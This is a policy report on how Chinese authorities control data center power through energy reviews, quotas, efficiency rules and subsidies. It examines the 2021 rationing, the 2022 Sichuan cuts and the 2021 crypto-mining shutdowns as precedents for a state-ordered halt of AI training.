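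Officials can also act after a site opens. If its energy use or emissions exceed the approved level by more than 10%, they order the operator to correct this by a deadline. For the 100 MW site, this would mean an average load above 110 MW over a year, which could happen if the operator installed more chips than it had declared. If an operator built or opened a site without passing the review, or passed it by splitting the project or submitting false documents, officials can order the operator to stop building or using the site. If the operator still fails to comply, they can ask the government to close the site.

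Officials can use these powers only when an operator has violated its approval. In late 2025, Beijing's development and reform commission checked several projects online, including two data center expansions, and found no violations at either expansion.

The region can also stop accepting applications, for as long as it chooses, from a prefecture that is far behind on its targets. A developer with a good project could then have to wait because of the record of the local steel or chemical industry.

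### Efficiency limits, green power and surcharges

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 means that cooling, lighting and power conversion use no energy. Ye reports that the national average fell from 1.54 to 1.48 in the last year of a three-year action plan that began in 2021.

The government's 2024 data center plan limited power usage effectiveness (PUE) to 1.25 for new large sites by the end of 2025, and to 1.2 for sites in the national hubs. PUE is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A site with a total load of 100 MW has 67 MW for computing at a PUE of 1.5 and 83 MW at a PUE of 1.2. Lowering PUE from 1.5 to 1.2 therefore gives a province about a quarter more computing from the same electricity.

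PUE does not measure chip efficiency. A data center can have an excellent PUE even if its chips need twice as much electricity for the same work, because PUE counts all the electricity they use as computing. The 2024 plan partly addresses this by requiring new sites to use servers that meet a separate efficiency standard.

The plan also required new data centers in the hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources by the end of 2025. Reviewers must treat a project's plan for renewable power as an important part of its energy-saving review. Operators can comply by buying green certificates, each of which represents a certain amount of renewable generation. These certificates are the only official proof of renewable use, according to *China* (Judge, 2025), an overview for the Uptime Institute, which sets data center standards. A site can therefore meet the requirement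 even if coal plants supply much of its power at night.

The government has been preparing a financial penalty for inefficient data centers. The 2024 plan called for a study of tiered electricity prices, which would rise the further a site fell short of the official efficiency standard. Shanghai had already gone further in 2021, when it gave data centers that exceeded the city's energy limit two years to improve. Those that did not would pay a higher electricity price, and their owners could not apply to build new ones.

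Under the same plan, local governments must speed up the review of AI computing centers that are part of the national plan for AI infrastructure, and must also guarantee their energy supply. In cities where data centers have been running for more than a year and are less than half full, officials should in principle plan no new large ones. In 2021 the NDRC and four other departments had also told local governments not to offer incentives to data centers outside the hubs, as Moss reported for the trade publication DatacenterDynamics.

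### Shanghai's quotas for ten data centers

Shanghai has little spare energy quota and a lot of demand for data centers, so in 2021 the city chose which individual projects to support. In April, its economy and informatization commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) and its development and reform commission announced support for about 30,000 standard racks in the first round, each holding equipment that uses 6 kW.

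Every project with more than 600 kW of rack power had to go through the city's selection. New buildings needed a PUE below 1.3 and, in principle, at least 3,000 racks. For each kilowatt, a data center also had to generate or support at least 200,000 yuan of revenue a year and pay at least 10,000 yuan in tax. If these figures apply to rack power, a site with 3,000 racks would have to generate or support 3.6 billion yuan of revenue a year and pay 180 million in tax.

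In July the commission published the names of ten projects, including an Alibaba Cloud computing center, the second phase of Tencent's AI computing center for the Yangtze River Delta, and a "supercomputing hub" owned by the software company Baosight. Each received 3,000 racks and 18 MW. At a PUE of 1.3, each would use about 205 GWh a year, the equivalent of 25,000 tonnes of standard coal.

The companies had four months to apply for the energy-saving review and prepare for construction, six months to start building and two years to open. The city could withdraw the quota from any company that missed a deadline. To prevent speculation in quotas, it barred companies from changing a project's owner, address or shareholders until five years after opening. Telecom operators could connect only data centers that had passed the review, so a company that built without approval would have had no network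 connection, in addition to electricity problems.

Through these conditions the city chose each data center's operator, site and size, and set a timetable. The ten projects totaled 180 MW of computing equipment, less than VNET's campus in Ulanqab alone has now. Companies that wanted to train large models had a strong reason to go elsewhere.

### Cheaper power for Chinese chips

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for some of China's largest data centers if they used Chinese chips. According to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025), the subsidies followed a central government ban on certain Nvidia chips in September. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent then faced higher costs because the Chinese replacements used more electricity. According to China Economic Review's summary of the account, Gansu,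 Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered the discounts after several technology companies complained to regulators. All three are computing hubs, so the discounts also fit the rule against incentives outside the hubs.

Chinese chips were 30–50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, according to Wccftech's *China is actually subsidizing electricity to cover up the power efficiency*. A chip that is 50% less efficient uses twice as much electricity for the same work, so at half the electricity price it costs as much to power as an H20 at full price. A chip that is 30% less efficient would cost about 29% less to power. The discount could therefore offset the chips' entire disadvantage in electricity costs, but not differences in speed or software. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, sees the discount as the government using cheap and abundant power, one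 of its few advantages over the United States in AI infrastructure.

For the 100 MW site, each 0.1 yuan off the price of a kilowatt-hour saves 87.6 million yuan a year, enough to influence where a company builds and which chips it buys. But discounts give officials little control over a company willing to pay the full price, and chips usually cost an AI developer far more than electricity does.

All reports of the discounts rely on unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, so the discounts' size and terms are less certain than the published rules. The discounts also may not be permanent. Inner Mongolia withdrew earlier electricity subsidies in 2022 to comply with central directives, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese tech giants struggle to power AI data center boom* (2025). The 2024 plan also ordered an end to discounts that local governments had created on their own for energy-hungry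 industries. If officials classed data centers as energy-hungry, the central government could use the order to end their discounts too.

Since then, the central government has focused more on supply. In June 2026, in its energy plan for 2026–2030, it included AI's power demand in the national energy strategy for the first time and called for closer coordination between electricity and computing (DIGITIMES, *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan*, 2026). *China Bets on Renewable Energy to Gain an AI Edge* (Liu, 2026) describes wind, solar and batteries as the source of cheaper power for data centers. DeepSeek's planned site in Ulanqab, with its Chinese-made chips, is the kind of project the discounts were meant to encourage, but there is no direct evidence that they led to it.

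### How fast quotas and prices work

The fastest of these decisions, an energy-saving review, takes about a month. Companies chosen by Shanghai had up to two years to open their data centers, and the city's inefficient data centers had two years to improve. The central government assesses provinces each year on the previous year. A higher electricity price takes effect with the next bill, but an operator can pay it and keep operating.

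Quotas and prices are strong tools for deciding how much computing capacity China will have in a few years, and in which provinces. A government that wanted to slow the growth of AI training could reject new sites at the review stage. This would not affect the chips already running, and a training run could finish before officials completed the steps needed to close a site that broke the rules.

### Why officials may not ration power to meet energy targets

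In the summer of 2021 the NDRC began publishing quarterly reviews of provinces' progress on dual control, and on August 17 it gave red alerts to ten provinces, including Guangdong and Jiangsu. Some provinces then cut power to factories to meet their targets quickly, during a coal shortage.

Two years later, the NDRC wrote the ban on blanket rationing for energy-saving targets into Article 15 of the Load Management Measures. The Measures do not explain the ban, but there are good reasons for it. Energy intensity is the ratio of energy use to GDP, so stopping a factory for a week lowers both and may barely improve the ratio. The factory's machines are no more efficient when they restart. Blanket cuts also hit efficient and wasteful companies alike, although dual control is supposed to move energy from wasteful companies to efficient ones. When fuel is already short, the cuts add to the disruption,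 which S&P Global blamed partly on provinces misinterpreting the policy.

The ban covers only indiscriminate rationing, and inefficient companies are still among the first to face restrictions in a real shortage. Shanghai's plan for the winter of 2024 still links rationing with energy-saving and industrial policy (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *上海市经济信息化委关于印发《2024年上海市迎峰度冬有序用电方案》的通知*, 2025). It gives priority to important users, companies in strategic emerging industries, and companies important for growth. An AI developer could probably claim a place in one of these groups.

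## Were data centers cut off in the 2021 rationing and the 2022 Sichuan drought?

China rationed electricity on a large scale in about 20 provinces in the autumn of 2021 and in Sichuan during a drought in August 2022. Both times, officials stopped large groups of factories within days. Some data centers had to run on diesel generators, but neither the news coverage nor the operators' accounts mention a grid company cutting off a large data center.

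### The 2021 rationing

The cuts began at the end of August 2021 and spread within about a month to 20 provinces and regions, by a count from the Chinese news site Jiemian cited in Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 30 September 2021* (2021). Most fell on energy-intensive factories. Goldman Sachs estimated that the cuts affected 44% of the country's industrial activity, and more than 20 listed companies announced that they had suspended production. The bank also lowered its forecast for China's economic growth that year from 8.2% to 7.8%, according to Energy Connects' *Guangdong Curtailing 11% of Peak Power Demand* (2021).

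The timing was unusual because demand for power normally falls in late September as the weather cools. Several market participants told S&P Global that it was better to ration power then than in the winter, since power plants could rebuild their coal stocks before the heating season started in mid-November.

Guangdong, the manufacturing center of southern China, had already rationed power to factories in May. Temperatures there in September were 3–4°C higher than in previous years. The provincial government estimated that each extra degree adds 2–3 GW to the load, so the heat would have added 6–12 GW. The load peaked at 141 GW in September, according to Caixin's *Guangdong Power Rationing Totaled 66 Days in 2021* (2022). This was 11%, or about 14 GW, more than a year earlier, so the weather probably explains much of the increase.

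Guangdong then limited industrial users to two or three days of power a week and other users to four or five, S&P Global reported. In the manufacturing city of Dongguan, a power supplier sent out text messages saying that ordinary factories would lose power for four days that week and energy-intensive plants for five, according to an employee cited in *Guangdong's Factories Face Longer Power Cuts Amid Coal Shortage* (Lin, 2021). By late September, the province was cutting 11% of its peak demand, according to Energy Connects. Based on the September record, that is about 15 GW, not far below the 19 GW that all of China's data centers drew on average in 2025.

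Guangdong rationed electricity on 66 days over the whole year, in its worst shortage in a decade. The count includes every day on which the province restricted any user, so a given factory may have been restricted on far fewer.

Other provinces used similar methods. Jiangsu alternately supplied industrial users for two days and cut them off for two. In Hunan, the State Grid company warned on September 22 that generators were at times falling short of demand by 3 to 6 million kilowatt-hours, according to Caixin's *Power Supply Squeeze Leads Several Chinese Provinces to Impose Restrictions* (2021). The unit should probably be kilowatts, which would make the shortfall 3–6 GW, because a gap at a given moment is measured in units of power.

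The three northeastern provinces, Liaoning, Jilin and Heilongjiang, had the most serious cuts. Together they have nearly 100 million people, and from September 23 many households lost power without warning, some for days. According to Jiemian, this happened only in the northeast.

Liaoning's grid company ran out of milder options within days. The province carried out three rounds of planned rationing from September 23 to 25, 2021, but the shortfall remained. The grid company then ordered emergency cuts across 14 cities to prevent the grid from collapsing, S&P Global reported. Today's rules include the same step from orderly power use to line cuts. The switch to emergency cuts would explain why residents had no notice.

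### Coal shortage and energy targets

China's power cuts had two main causes that autumn, and they affected different provinces to different degrees.

The first was a shortage of coal-fired power. The economy had recovered strongly from the pandemic, and electricity consumption in the first eight months of 2021 was 13.8% higher than a year earlier. Coal and natural gas prices reached record highs, but the state regulated the price at which most plants sold their electricity. Many plants lost money on every kilowatt-hour, and some operators chose to produce less. In late July, the NDRC approved a 20% increase in retail prices at peak hours, but fuel costs rose faster.

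The second cause was dual control, the system of provincial energy targets. After the NDRC issued red alerts on August 17, some local governments rushed to meet their targets before the end of the year. They rationed power "even when there is not a shortage," Shi Xunpeng, an energy researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, told Carbon Brief.

The Chinese magazine Caijing grouped several provinces by the cause of their power cuts, and Caixin reported on the northeast. The table combines their findings, as summarized by Carbon Brief, with the form the cuts took.

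| Province | Main cause reported | Form of the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Guangdong | Power shortage | Factories supplied two or three days a week, or only in off-peak hours |
| Hunan, Anhui | Power shortage | Factories moved to off-peak hours |
| Jiangsu | Energy targets | Two days with power, two days without |
| Zhejiang, Yunnan | Energy targets | Local governments ordered factories to cut back |
| Liaoning, Jilin, Heilongjiang | Coal shortage and a sharp fall in wind power | Emergency cuts that reached homes |

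Provinces that could have supplied their factories stopped them anyway to meet their energy targets, which is also why so many did so within weeks of the NDRC's warning. The targets do not explain the blackouts in the northeast, where the grid was close to failure. A province trying to lower its energy use would have had no reason to cut off homes without warning.

The coal shortage explains the rationing in the northeast and most of the rationing in Guangdong, which began in May, three months before the NDRC's warning. But the two causes could overlap. Guangdong was also among the ten provinces the NDRC had warned, and every day a factory stood idle for lack of power reduced the province's total energy use, so officials there had less reason than usual to avoid rationing.

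In Guangdong and the northeast, officials rationed electricity because the grid was short of it. In Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Yunnan, they stopped factories as a matter of policy, using the same grid companies and much the same methods. The NDRC has since banned blanket rationing as a way to carry out policy, but the 2021 cuts show that local officials could cut off large users this way and that companies complied.

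Supply recovered within about two months. The government ordered more coal production and, in October, let the price of coal-fired power move within a wider range so plants could cover more of their fuel costs. By mid-November the grid was almost back to normal in the cities where the data center operator GDS has its sites.

### Data centers during the 2021 rationing

GDS, one of China's largest data center companies, runs sites in and around the biggest cities. On its November 16, 2021 earnings call, it told investors that it had spent 19 million yuan on backup power in the third quarter, while grid supply was limited (GDS, 2021). Its backup power cost about three times as much per kilowatt-hour as grid power.

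GDS did not say how much electricity this was, but figures from the same call allow a rough estimate. It paid an average of about 0.65 yuan per kWh for coal-fired power from the grid in its main markets, so its backup power would have cost about 1.95 yuan:

19 million yuan ÷ 1.95 yuan per kWh ≈ 9.7 million kWh = 9.7 GWh

At the time, GDS was using a little under 4,300 GWh a year, or about 1,070 GWh a quarter. Diesel generators would have supplied about 0.9% of its electricity that quarter, enough to run a 20 MW load for 20 days or the whole company for about 20 hours. The rationing therefore reached some of GDS's data centers but affected only a small part of the company's load.

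GDS did not name the sites or say whether the grid company had switched off lines or only told the sites to draw less power. It also did not report any interruption to its customers' computers. An outage at a large site would normally have been worth mentioning to investors, since customers pay for uninterrupted power, so the generators probably kept the computers running.

At these prices, a 100 MW data center running entirely on generators would pay about 4.7 million yuan a day for power instead of 1.6 million. An operator could afford the extra 3.1 million for days or weeks if the alternative was to cut off service to its customers.

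In autumn 2021, Tim Chen, chief financial officer of VNET, which has since built the large campus in Ulanqab, mentioned "some power control measures" but did not describe them (VNET (2021)). In summer 2022, he said that in areas short of electricity, some data centers would need to switch to diesel or the company would stock up on it, "not dissimilar to last year and early parts of this year" (VNET (2022)). VNET's experience in 2021 was therefore probably similar to that of GDS.

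Management at a third operator, Chindata, called the impact of the power shortage "very limited, next to zero" on the *CD Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), and gave much of the credit to the company's choice of regions with plenty of energy. Much of Chindata's 370 MW of IT capacity in service was on large campuses in northern China, which resembled today's AI campuses more than GDS's urban data centers did.

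These three companies are only part of the industry. Chindata used 1,215 GWh in the first nine months of 2021, or about 1.6 TWh a year. Together, Chindata and GDS used about 6 TWh a year, less than 8% of national data center consumption even by the lowest official estimate for 2022. Telecom companies, banks and public bodies also run many data centers, but do not report on them as these companies do. A forced shutdown could have happened at one of those sites, or been disclosed only in a cloud company's notice to its customers.

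Other effects of the shortage on the industry outlasted the cuts. Many of GDS's customers installed new servers more slowly, partly because of the energy shortage and partly because servers were hard to get. GDS expected approvals and energy quotas in the largest cities to become even harder to obtain, and Guangdong had announced that it would approve very few new data centers for several years. GDS responded by buying projects that other developers had already started, including a group in Guangdong with more than 250 MW of planned IT capacity.

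Electricity prices also rose, and by August 2022 they were up 20% in all of GDS's main markets, the most that the new rules allowed (GDS (2022)). Even if the increase applied to only half of the 0.65 yuan that GDS paid per kWh, it would have cost the company about 280 million yuan a year at its 2021 consumption, before it passed some of this on to customers. That is about 15 times what GDS spent on backup power during the rationing, so for this company at least, the higher price mattered much more than the cuts.

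### The 2022 cuts in Sichuan

Chindata credited its easy time in 2021 to being in regions with abundant energy. Sichuan had seemed to be one of them. It produces about 30% of China's hydropower and normally sends a large surplus to other provinces, according to Reuters' *The power crunch in China's Sichuan and why it matters* (2022). But relying on hydropower also made the province dependent on rain.

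Hydropower provides about 80% of Sichuan's electricity, and by mid-August 2022 heat and drought had cut its output by half (Ma and Liao, 2022, *China's Sichuan Province Rations Power as Record Heat, Drought Halves Hydropower Output*). The province had lost roughly 40% of its usual generation. Meanwhile, as people turned on their air conditioners, peak load in August rose to more than 25% above its level a year earlier (Han and Chia, 2022, *Dual extremes led to severe power shortage in Sichuan, China*). Cooling rose from its usual 20–25% of consumption at peak hours to 40–50%, roughly enough to explain the whole increase.

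Sichuan had little backup generation. In the previous five years, its peak load had grown by 43%, but the capacity of plants that operators can turn up when needed had grown by only 11%. The province had added less than 1.3 GW of coal-fired capacity in a decade because of government limits on coal.

On Monday, August 15, the provincial economic and information department and State Grid's Sichuan company issued a joint emergency notice ordering all industrial users in 19 of the province's 21 cities and prefectures to stop production, according to China Daily's *Sichuan cuts industrial power to support residents* (2022). The only exceptions were Panzhihua and Liangshan. The order widened earlier industrial cuts, according to Global Times' *Firms in Sichuan see limited impact from industrial power cuts* (2022), and was due to last until August 20. *Why Is Southwest China's Chengdu Rationing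 Electricity* (2022), in the magazine That's, reports that factories could keep only the electricity they needed for safety.

Han and Chia put the load of the industrial users that had to stop at nearly 7 GW. This is about 26 times what VNET's Ulanqab campus would draw at full load. They say the suspension began on August 14, a day before China Daily dates the notice. Either way, companies had very little time to prepare.

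Stopping the factories did not save enough power. On August 16 the state-owned power company in Dazhou, a city of 5.4 million people, said it would cut off homes only if every other measure failed. The next day it announced rolling blackouts for homes, offices and shopping malls, the South China Morning Post reported. Each area would lose power for up to three hours at a time, or longer if the shortfall grew. In Chengdu, the provincial capital, the subway dimmed the lights in its stations, according to Caixin's *Southwest China Power Cuts Spread to Households* (2022), and office buildings switched off their central air conditioning. Some charging stations for electric cars also stopped working, according to Yicai Global's *Power Rationing in Sichuan, Chongqing Upends EV Charging, Battery Swapping*.

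On August 21, a day after the factory shutdown was supposed to end, the provincial government declared its highest level of emergency response. By then, manufacturers of battery and solar materials had learned that the suspension would continue, according to Caixin's *Southwest Chinese Province Extends Factory Power Cuts* (2022). Daniel's *Shanghai turns out the lights as China struggles to maintain power supplies* (2022) gave the new end date as August 25. Other parts of the country had begun their own restrictions by then.

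Rain and cooler weather ended the shortage, and Sichuan restored power in stages. By August 28, supply was back to normal for shops in Chengdu and Mianyang and for small industrial and commercial users. Large industrial users were regaining it gradually, while the most energy-intensive industries still had to wait for official notice, according to a report by the state broadcaster CCTV summarized by DW (2022). Most of the restrictions in Sichuan and neighboring Chongqing were over by August 29, according to Everstream Analytics, which tracks supply chain risks. The factories had been idle for up to two weeks.

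### Why Sichuan kept exporting power

Sichuan kept exporting electricity to other provinces while its own factories were idle. In 2021 it had exported a third of the electricity it generated. Provincial governments usually negotiate these exports for one or more years at a time, and Han and Chia note that it may not be possible to adjust the contracts immediately. In addition, dispatch centers above the provincial level control the power lines between provinces.

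A provincial government therefore has more control over the electricity users in its territory than over the power plants there. Sichuan could stop factories using 7 GW in about a day, but it could not simply keep its hydropower for itself. By August 26 it was receiving electricity from other provinces, Reuters reported.

A data center in a province with a large electricity surplus can therefore still face a shortage if that surplus has already been sold, even in the Chengdu-Chongqing computing hub.

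### Data centers during the Sichuan cuts

There is less evidence about data centers for Sichuan than for 2021, and none of it describes a particular site in the province.

The most direct statement comes from VNET's call on its second-quarter results, held during the heat wave. When an analyst asked how the shortages would affect the company's costs, Chen said that affected data centers would need to switch to diesel or store it in case of a shortfall, and that the cost would show up in the second half of the year. The transcript records his example of an affected area as "switch-1," which may well be a mishearing of "Sichuan." Chen was describing what data centers in such areas have to do, so his answer does not prove that a VNET site there ran on generators that month. VNET's managers did not mention the power cuts in their prepared remarks on the third-quarter results (VNET (2022)).

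GDS had more reason to comment, because it was already buying renewable power directly for sites in Chengdu and Chongqing in 2021. On a call on August 23, 2022, two days after Sichuan declared the emergency, its managers talked about higher electricity prices and the heat, which had made cooling less efficient, but not about power cuts or generators. They did not mention either in November, when they reported that electricity had cost 31.6% of service revenue in the third quarter, up from 28.8% a year earlier (GDS (2022)).

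This silence is weak evidence that GDS's sites in Sichuan had no serious trouble in August. The company had volunteered the figure of 19 million yuan a year before, so it would probably have mentioned a similar expense. But Chengdu is a small part of its business, and a few days on generators there may not have seemed worth mentioning to investors.

Chindata's main campuses were outside the affected area. On the *CD Q2 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), its managers acknowledged power shortages in the east and south of the country but said supply at their main sites was relatively adequate.

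The wording of the Sichuan order may also have mattered, because it applied to industrial users and a data center is not clearly one. If Sichuan's officials classed data centers as ordinary businesses, as Shanghai's 2021 winter plan did, the order did not cover them and they faced only the milder measures for commercial users. The classification would also have affected whether they were among the first to return to normal supply, as ordinary businesses, or among the last, as energy-intensive industry.

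Officials may also have deliberately spared some data centers, such as those of telecom companies, which belong to a protected category under the current rules. No document from either event shows this. Data centers may not have mattered enough for officials to make a decision about them, since Sichuan could cut nearly 7 GW of demand from its energy-intensive industries alone.

### How much the two events prove

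These events show most clearly how quickly and widely officials can cut power. In Sichuan, officials stopped an entire class of large users across most of the province within about a day and kept them closed for up to two weeks. Guangdong held back about 15 GW and rationed power on 66 days in one year. Cutting off a single large data center would be a much smaller task than either, which supports the suggestion in Shenzhen's plan that speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

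Most factories shut down their own machines when officials told them to stop, knowing that the grid company could enforce the order. The northeast is the only place with clear evidence that a grid company made large-scale emergency cuts, and it had little choice there about whom the cuts affected. Neither the 2021 rationing nor the 2022 drought shows how a grid company would deal with an operator determined to keep running.

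Factories are also easier to stop than data centers. Few have enough generators to replace their whole grid supply, so most have to stop production when they lose it. GDS and VNET could switch to diesel, which was enough for officials who only needed to reduce the load on the grid. There is no sign that officials tried to stop the computing itself in 2021 or 2022, so those events provide little evidence about whether they could have.

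## What happened when the state cut power to cryptocurrency mines?

A cryptocurrency mine is a building full of specialized computers that earn newly issued digital coins, mostly bitcoin, by competing to solve numerical puzzles. Like an AI data center, it runs day and night and draws a large, steady amount of power from a single point on the grid.

A few months before the 2021 rationing, Chinese officials set out to close the country's cryptocurrency mines, and in Sichuan they told power companies to stop supplying them. Sichuan had spare hydropower that season, and the officials' aim was to end the computing itself. This is the nearest precedent for a halt, meaning a stop to AI training that the state orders and keeps in force against the operator's wishes.

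### From energy targets to a national campaign

Inner Mongolia acted first, to meet its dual-control targets. CoinDesk's *Inner Mongolia to Shut Down Crypto Mining Industry* (2021) reports that the NDRC had criticized the region for failing to control its energy use. Its early measures were mild. In August 2020 the region judged 21 of its 30 mines "unqualified", withdrew their cheap electricity and encouraged them to leave or become cloud computing companies, the news site Forkast reported. Jiang Zhuoer, head of the mining company BTC.TOP, said this had little effect on the business, which by then kept most of its machines in Xinjiang.

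On February 25, 2021, Inner Mongolia's planners published a draft that would close every cryptocurrency mine in the region by the end of April, according to Caixin's *Bitcoin Mining's Days Are Numbered in One China Province* (2021). The final notice followed on March 9, China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021) reports. The region had about 8% of the world's bitcoin mining at the time.

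The campaign became national in May, when the State Council promised for the first time to crack down on bitcoin mining (Barrett, *Another Chinese province bans Bitcoin mining*, 2021). One motive was the financial risk from speculation in the coins. Officials had also concluded that the mines' demand for electricity was contributing to illegal and dangerous coal extraction (Fortune, *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?*, 2021).

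Days later, Inner Mongolia proposed revoking the business licenses of telecom and internet companies that mined cryptocurrency (Caixin, *Walls Close In on Cryptocurrency Miners in Inner Mongolia*, 2021). The draft rules also covered industrial parks, data centers and cybercafes (Feng, *China bitcoin*). The region had just opened a platform where the public could report mines (Carbon Brief, *China Briefing, 27 May 2021*, 2021).

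Xinjiang followed in June, when officials told power plants in the Zhundong industrial zone to close the mines there by June 9. Mines with a combined load of 1.9 GW reportedly shut down, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge*. That is about a tenth of the average load of all of China's data centers in 2025.

### Sichuan's order of June 18, 2021

Sichuan was the obvious next place for those machines. Miners used to truck their equipment there every summer for cheap hydropower, and in 2020 the province's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% at the start of the rainy season to 61.1% at its peak, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021).

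The Sichuan government had encouraged cryptocurrency mining. It had set up industrial parks for heavy users of electricity, to use summer hydropower that would otherwise be wasted, and since 2020 it had admitted dozens of mines. The mines registered with the government and paid it and State Grid a premium in return for a stable supply from the grid (The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply*). In early June the provincial energy bureau called in the state-owned power companies and asked how many mines they supplied and how closing them would affect the hydropower business.

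The order came on Friday, June 18, from the bureau and the province's development and reform commission. It went to local governments, State Grid's Sichuan company and the other state-owned power companies in the province. CoinDesk published a full translation, which sets out four tasks:

1. Local governments, with help from State Grid and a provincial energy company, had to close 26 named sites by Sunday, June 20. State Grid had already reported these sites as likely mines. The commission would track their electricity use and report on progress every day.
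2. The power companies had to check their own customers, cut off any mine they found at once, and report the results by June 25.
3. Local governments had to search their territory and close any other mines, also reporting by June 25. They could not approve new ones.
4. Local governments were responsible for the result and for keeping the public calm.

The sources differ slightly on the first task. Ye and Feng, in *China's cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop*, write that State Grid's Sichuan company had to close the 26 sites, and The Block also describes the measure as an order to cut their power supply. China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) calls the sites "suspected" mines that the province would shut if it confirmed they were mines. Officials had two days to do this, so they can't have spent long on confirmation.

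Some miners in the Sichuan city of Ya'an received notice on Thursday night to stop mining and inspect their own operations. According to Chinese media, the electricity supply to all cryptocurrency mines in the province ended at midnight on Sunday. A former miner told AFP that working groups came to check that operators had shut down and removed their machines, Hong Kong Free Press reported. Removing the machines made the closure last, because reconnecting the power to an empty hall would not restart mining.

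### How much mining stopped

Analysts can measure the effect from outside because the bitcoin network's results are public. The network's computing rate is the number of guesses all its machines make per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second.

The Block found that the Bitcoin network's hash rate had a one-day average of 111 EH/s by June 19, compared with a seven-day average of 127 EH/s before the order. This 13% fall is weak evidence by itself. Analysts infer the hash rate from how often miners complete a block of transactions, normally about 144 times a day, so chance alone moves a one-day estimate by around 8%.

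Miners combine their machines in pools and share the rewards. Three of the five largest pools lost 10–22% of their computing rate after the order. 1THash, the private pool of a Sichuan company, lost 46% in 24 hours.

Bitcoin's hash rate reached its lowest point on June 27, at 57 EH/s, 55% below its level before Sichuan's order, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) puts the fall for June as a whole at 38%, a steadier measure than one day's reading. Other regions were closing mines in the same weeks, so the share of the fall caused by Sichuan's order is unknown.

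China's share of world mining fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, and data from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance showed it at zero in July and August 2021. The real share was higher. The center locates miners by their internet addresses, using data from a few cooperating pools that make up about a third of the network (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*), so a miner in China who connects through a foreign server appears to be abroad.

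The 38% fall in global mining power was not calculated from miners' IP addresses, so most Chinese mining really did stop. If China had 46% of the world's mining power and the world lost 38%, roughly one-sixth of Chinese mining would have kept running. The remainder was smaller if mining abroad grew in June or if China's share had already fallen since April.

### Where the machines went

Miners had been moving between provinces for years, and after the ban they also moved abroad. Between April and August 2021, the United States' share of world mining rose from 16.8% to 35.4% and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%, according to Rauchs.

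These shares exaggerate the movement. The loss of China's 46% would alone have raised the American share to 31%. But computing power in the United States also grew, from 26 EH/s in June to 43 EH/s in August. Some of this was presumably equipment from China, and some was new equipment that would have gone to China before the ban. By December 21 the whole network was back at 194 EH/s, close to its level before the crackdown.

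Moving to Kazakhstan gave miners only limited relief. Repeated power outages there in late 2021 forced them to suspend work, and the government raised taxes on mining and began to close unregistered sites.

### How officials found the mines

The mines that had followed the rules were the easiest to find. Most of the 26 sites on Sichuan's list were in the official parks, so the government had their registrations and State Grid had their meter readings. The commission could use the same meters to check daily whether a site had stopped.

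Some mines posed as cloud computing businesses or data centers to avoid supervision, according to 环球网. Meters are less useful for detecting these mines because their electricity use looks much like that of a real data center.

Shanghai made data center operators responsible for cryptocurrency mining by their customers. In 2022 the city's economy and informatization commission told every operator to check its own sites and its users for mining, stop any it found, and sign a pledge by June 25. Operators that broke the pledge would face higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

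Many other mines in Sichuan and Yunnan bought electricity directly from small hydropower stations, which was cheaper because they paid no grid fees. State Grid therefore could not meter their use or cut off their power. The stations' owners knew about the mines but would lose customers by reporting them. The Sichuan order covered these mines, but The Block doubted that it would be as effective against them as against mines on the grid.

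Yunnan's energy bureau told local authorities to clean up mines that bypassed the state grid, but it did not ban mining as such. Barrett points out that pushing miners onto the grid would let officials cut them off later. In Xinjiang's Zhundong zone, officials gave the order to the power plants instead. Ordering plants directly probably works better with a few big plants in one industrial zone than with small stations scattered along mountain rivers.

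Some data centers, like Zhongjin Data's site in Ulanqab, have a dedicated line from a wind or solar farm. If a dispatch center switched off the public line, the farm could keep supplying the site when the weather allowed, so officials would need to cut that supply too. They would know where these sites are, because the projects need local approval and are still few.

### The return of covert mining

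After the closures, the central government banned new mining projects nationwide in September 2021 and made the ban part of how it grades local governments on saving energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). The NDRC also added mining to its list of industries to eliminate. In November it targeted industrial-scale mining and mining by state-owned organizations, according to Ouyang's *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (2021).

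China reappeared in the Cambridge data in September 2021, the month of the national ban, with 22% of world mining. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it more likely that many miners had never stopped, but had hidden behind foreign servers over the summer and switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer. Miners earn more through a nearby server, because a slow connection makes them more likely to finish a block too late to earn the reward.

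Mining has continued in China since the 2021 ban. The mining company Luxor put China's share of global bitcoin mining at 14% in late 2025 (TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly*, 2025), while the data firm CryptoQuant estimated 15–20% (Blockhead's *China reclaims position as major bitcoin mining hub despite 2021 ban*, 2025). Industry sources kept naming Xinjiang as a mining location, though no regional figures exist. Equipment sales also suggest continued mining, as the mining machine maker Canaan earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022.

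About 400,000 machines in Xinjiang shut down in December 2025 during a new round of enforcement, according to Luxor's quarterly estimate, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). China's computing rate fell by 14%. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen slightly further, but China still ranked third in the world, behind the United States and Russia.

| Date | China's share of world mining | China's computing rate | Source |
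|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | | Rauchs |
| April 2021 | 46% | | Rauchs |
| July–August 2021 | 0% (reported) | 0 (reported) | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
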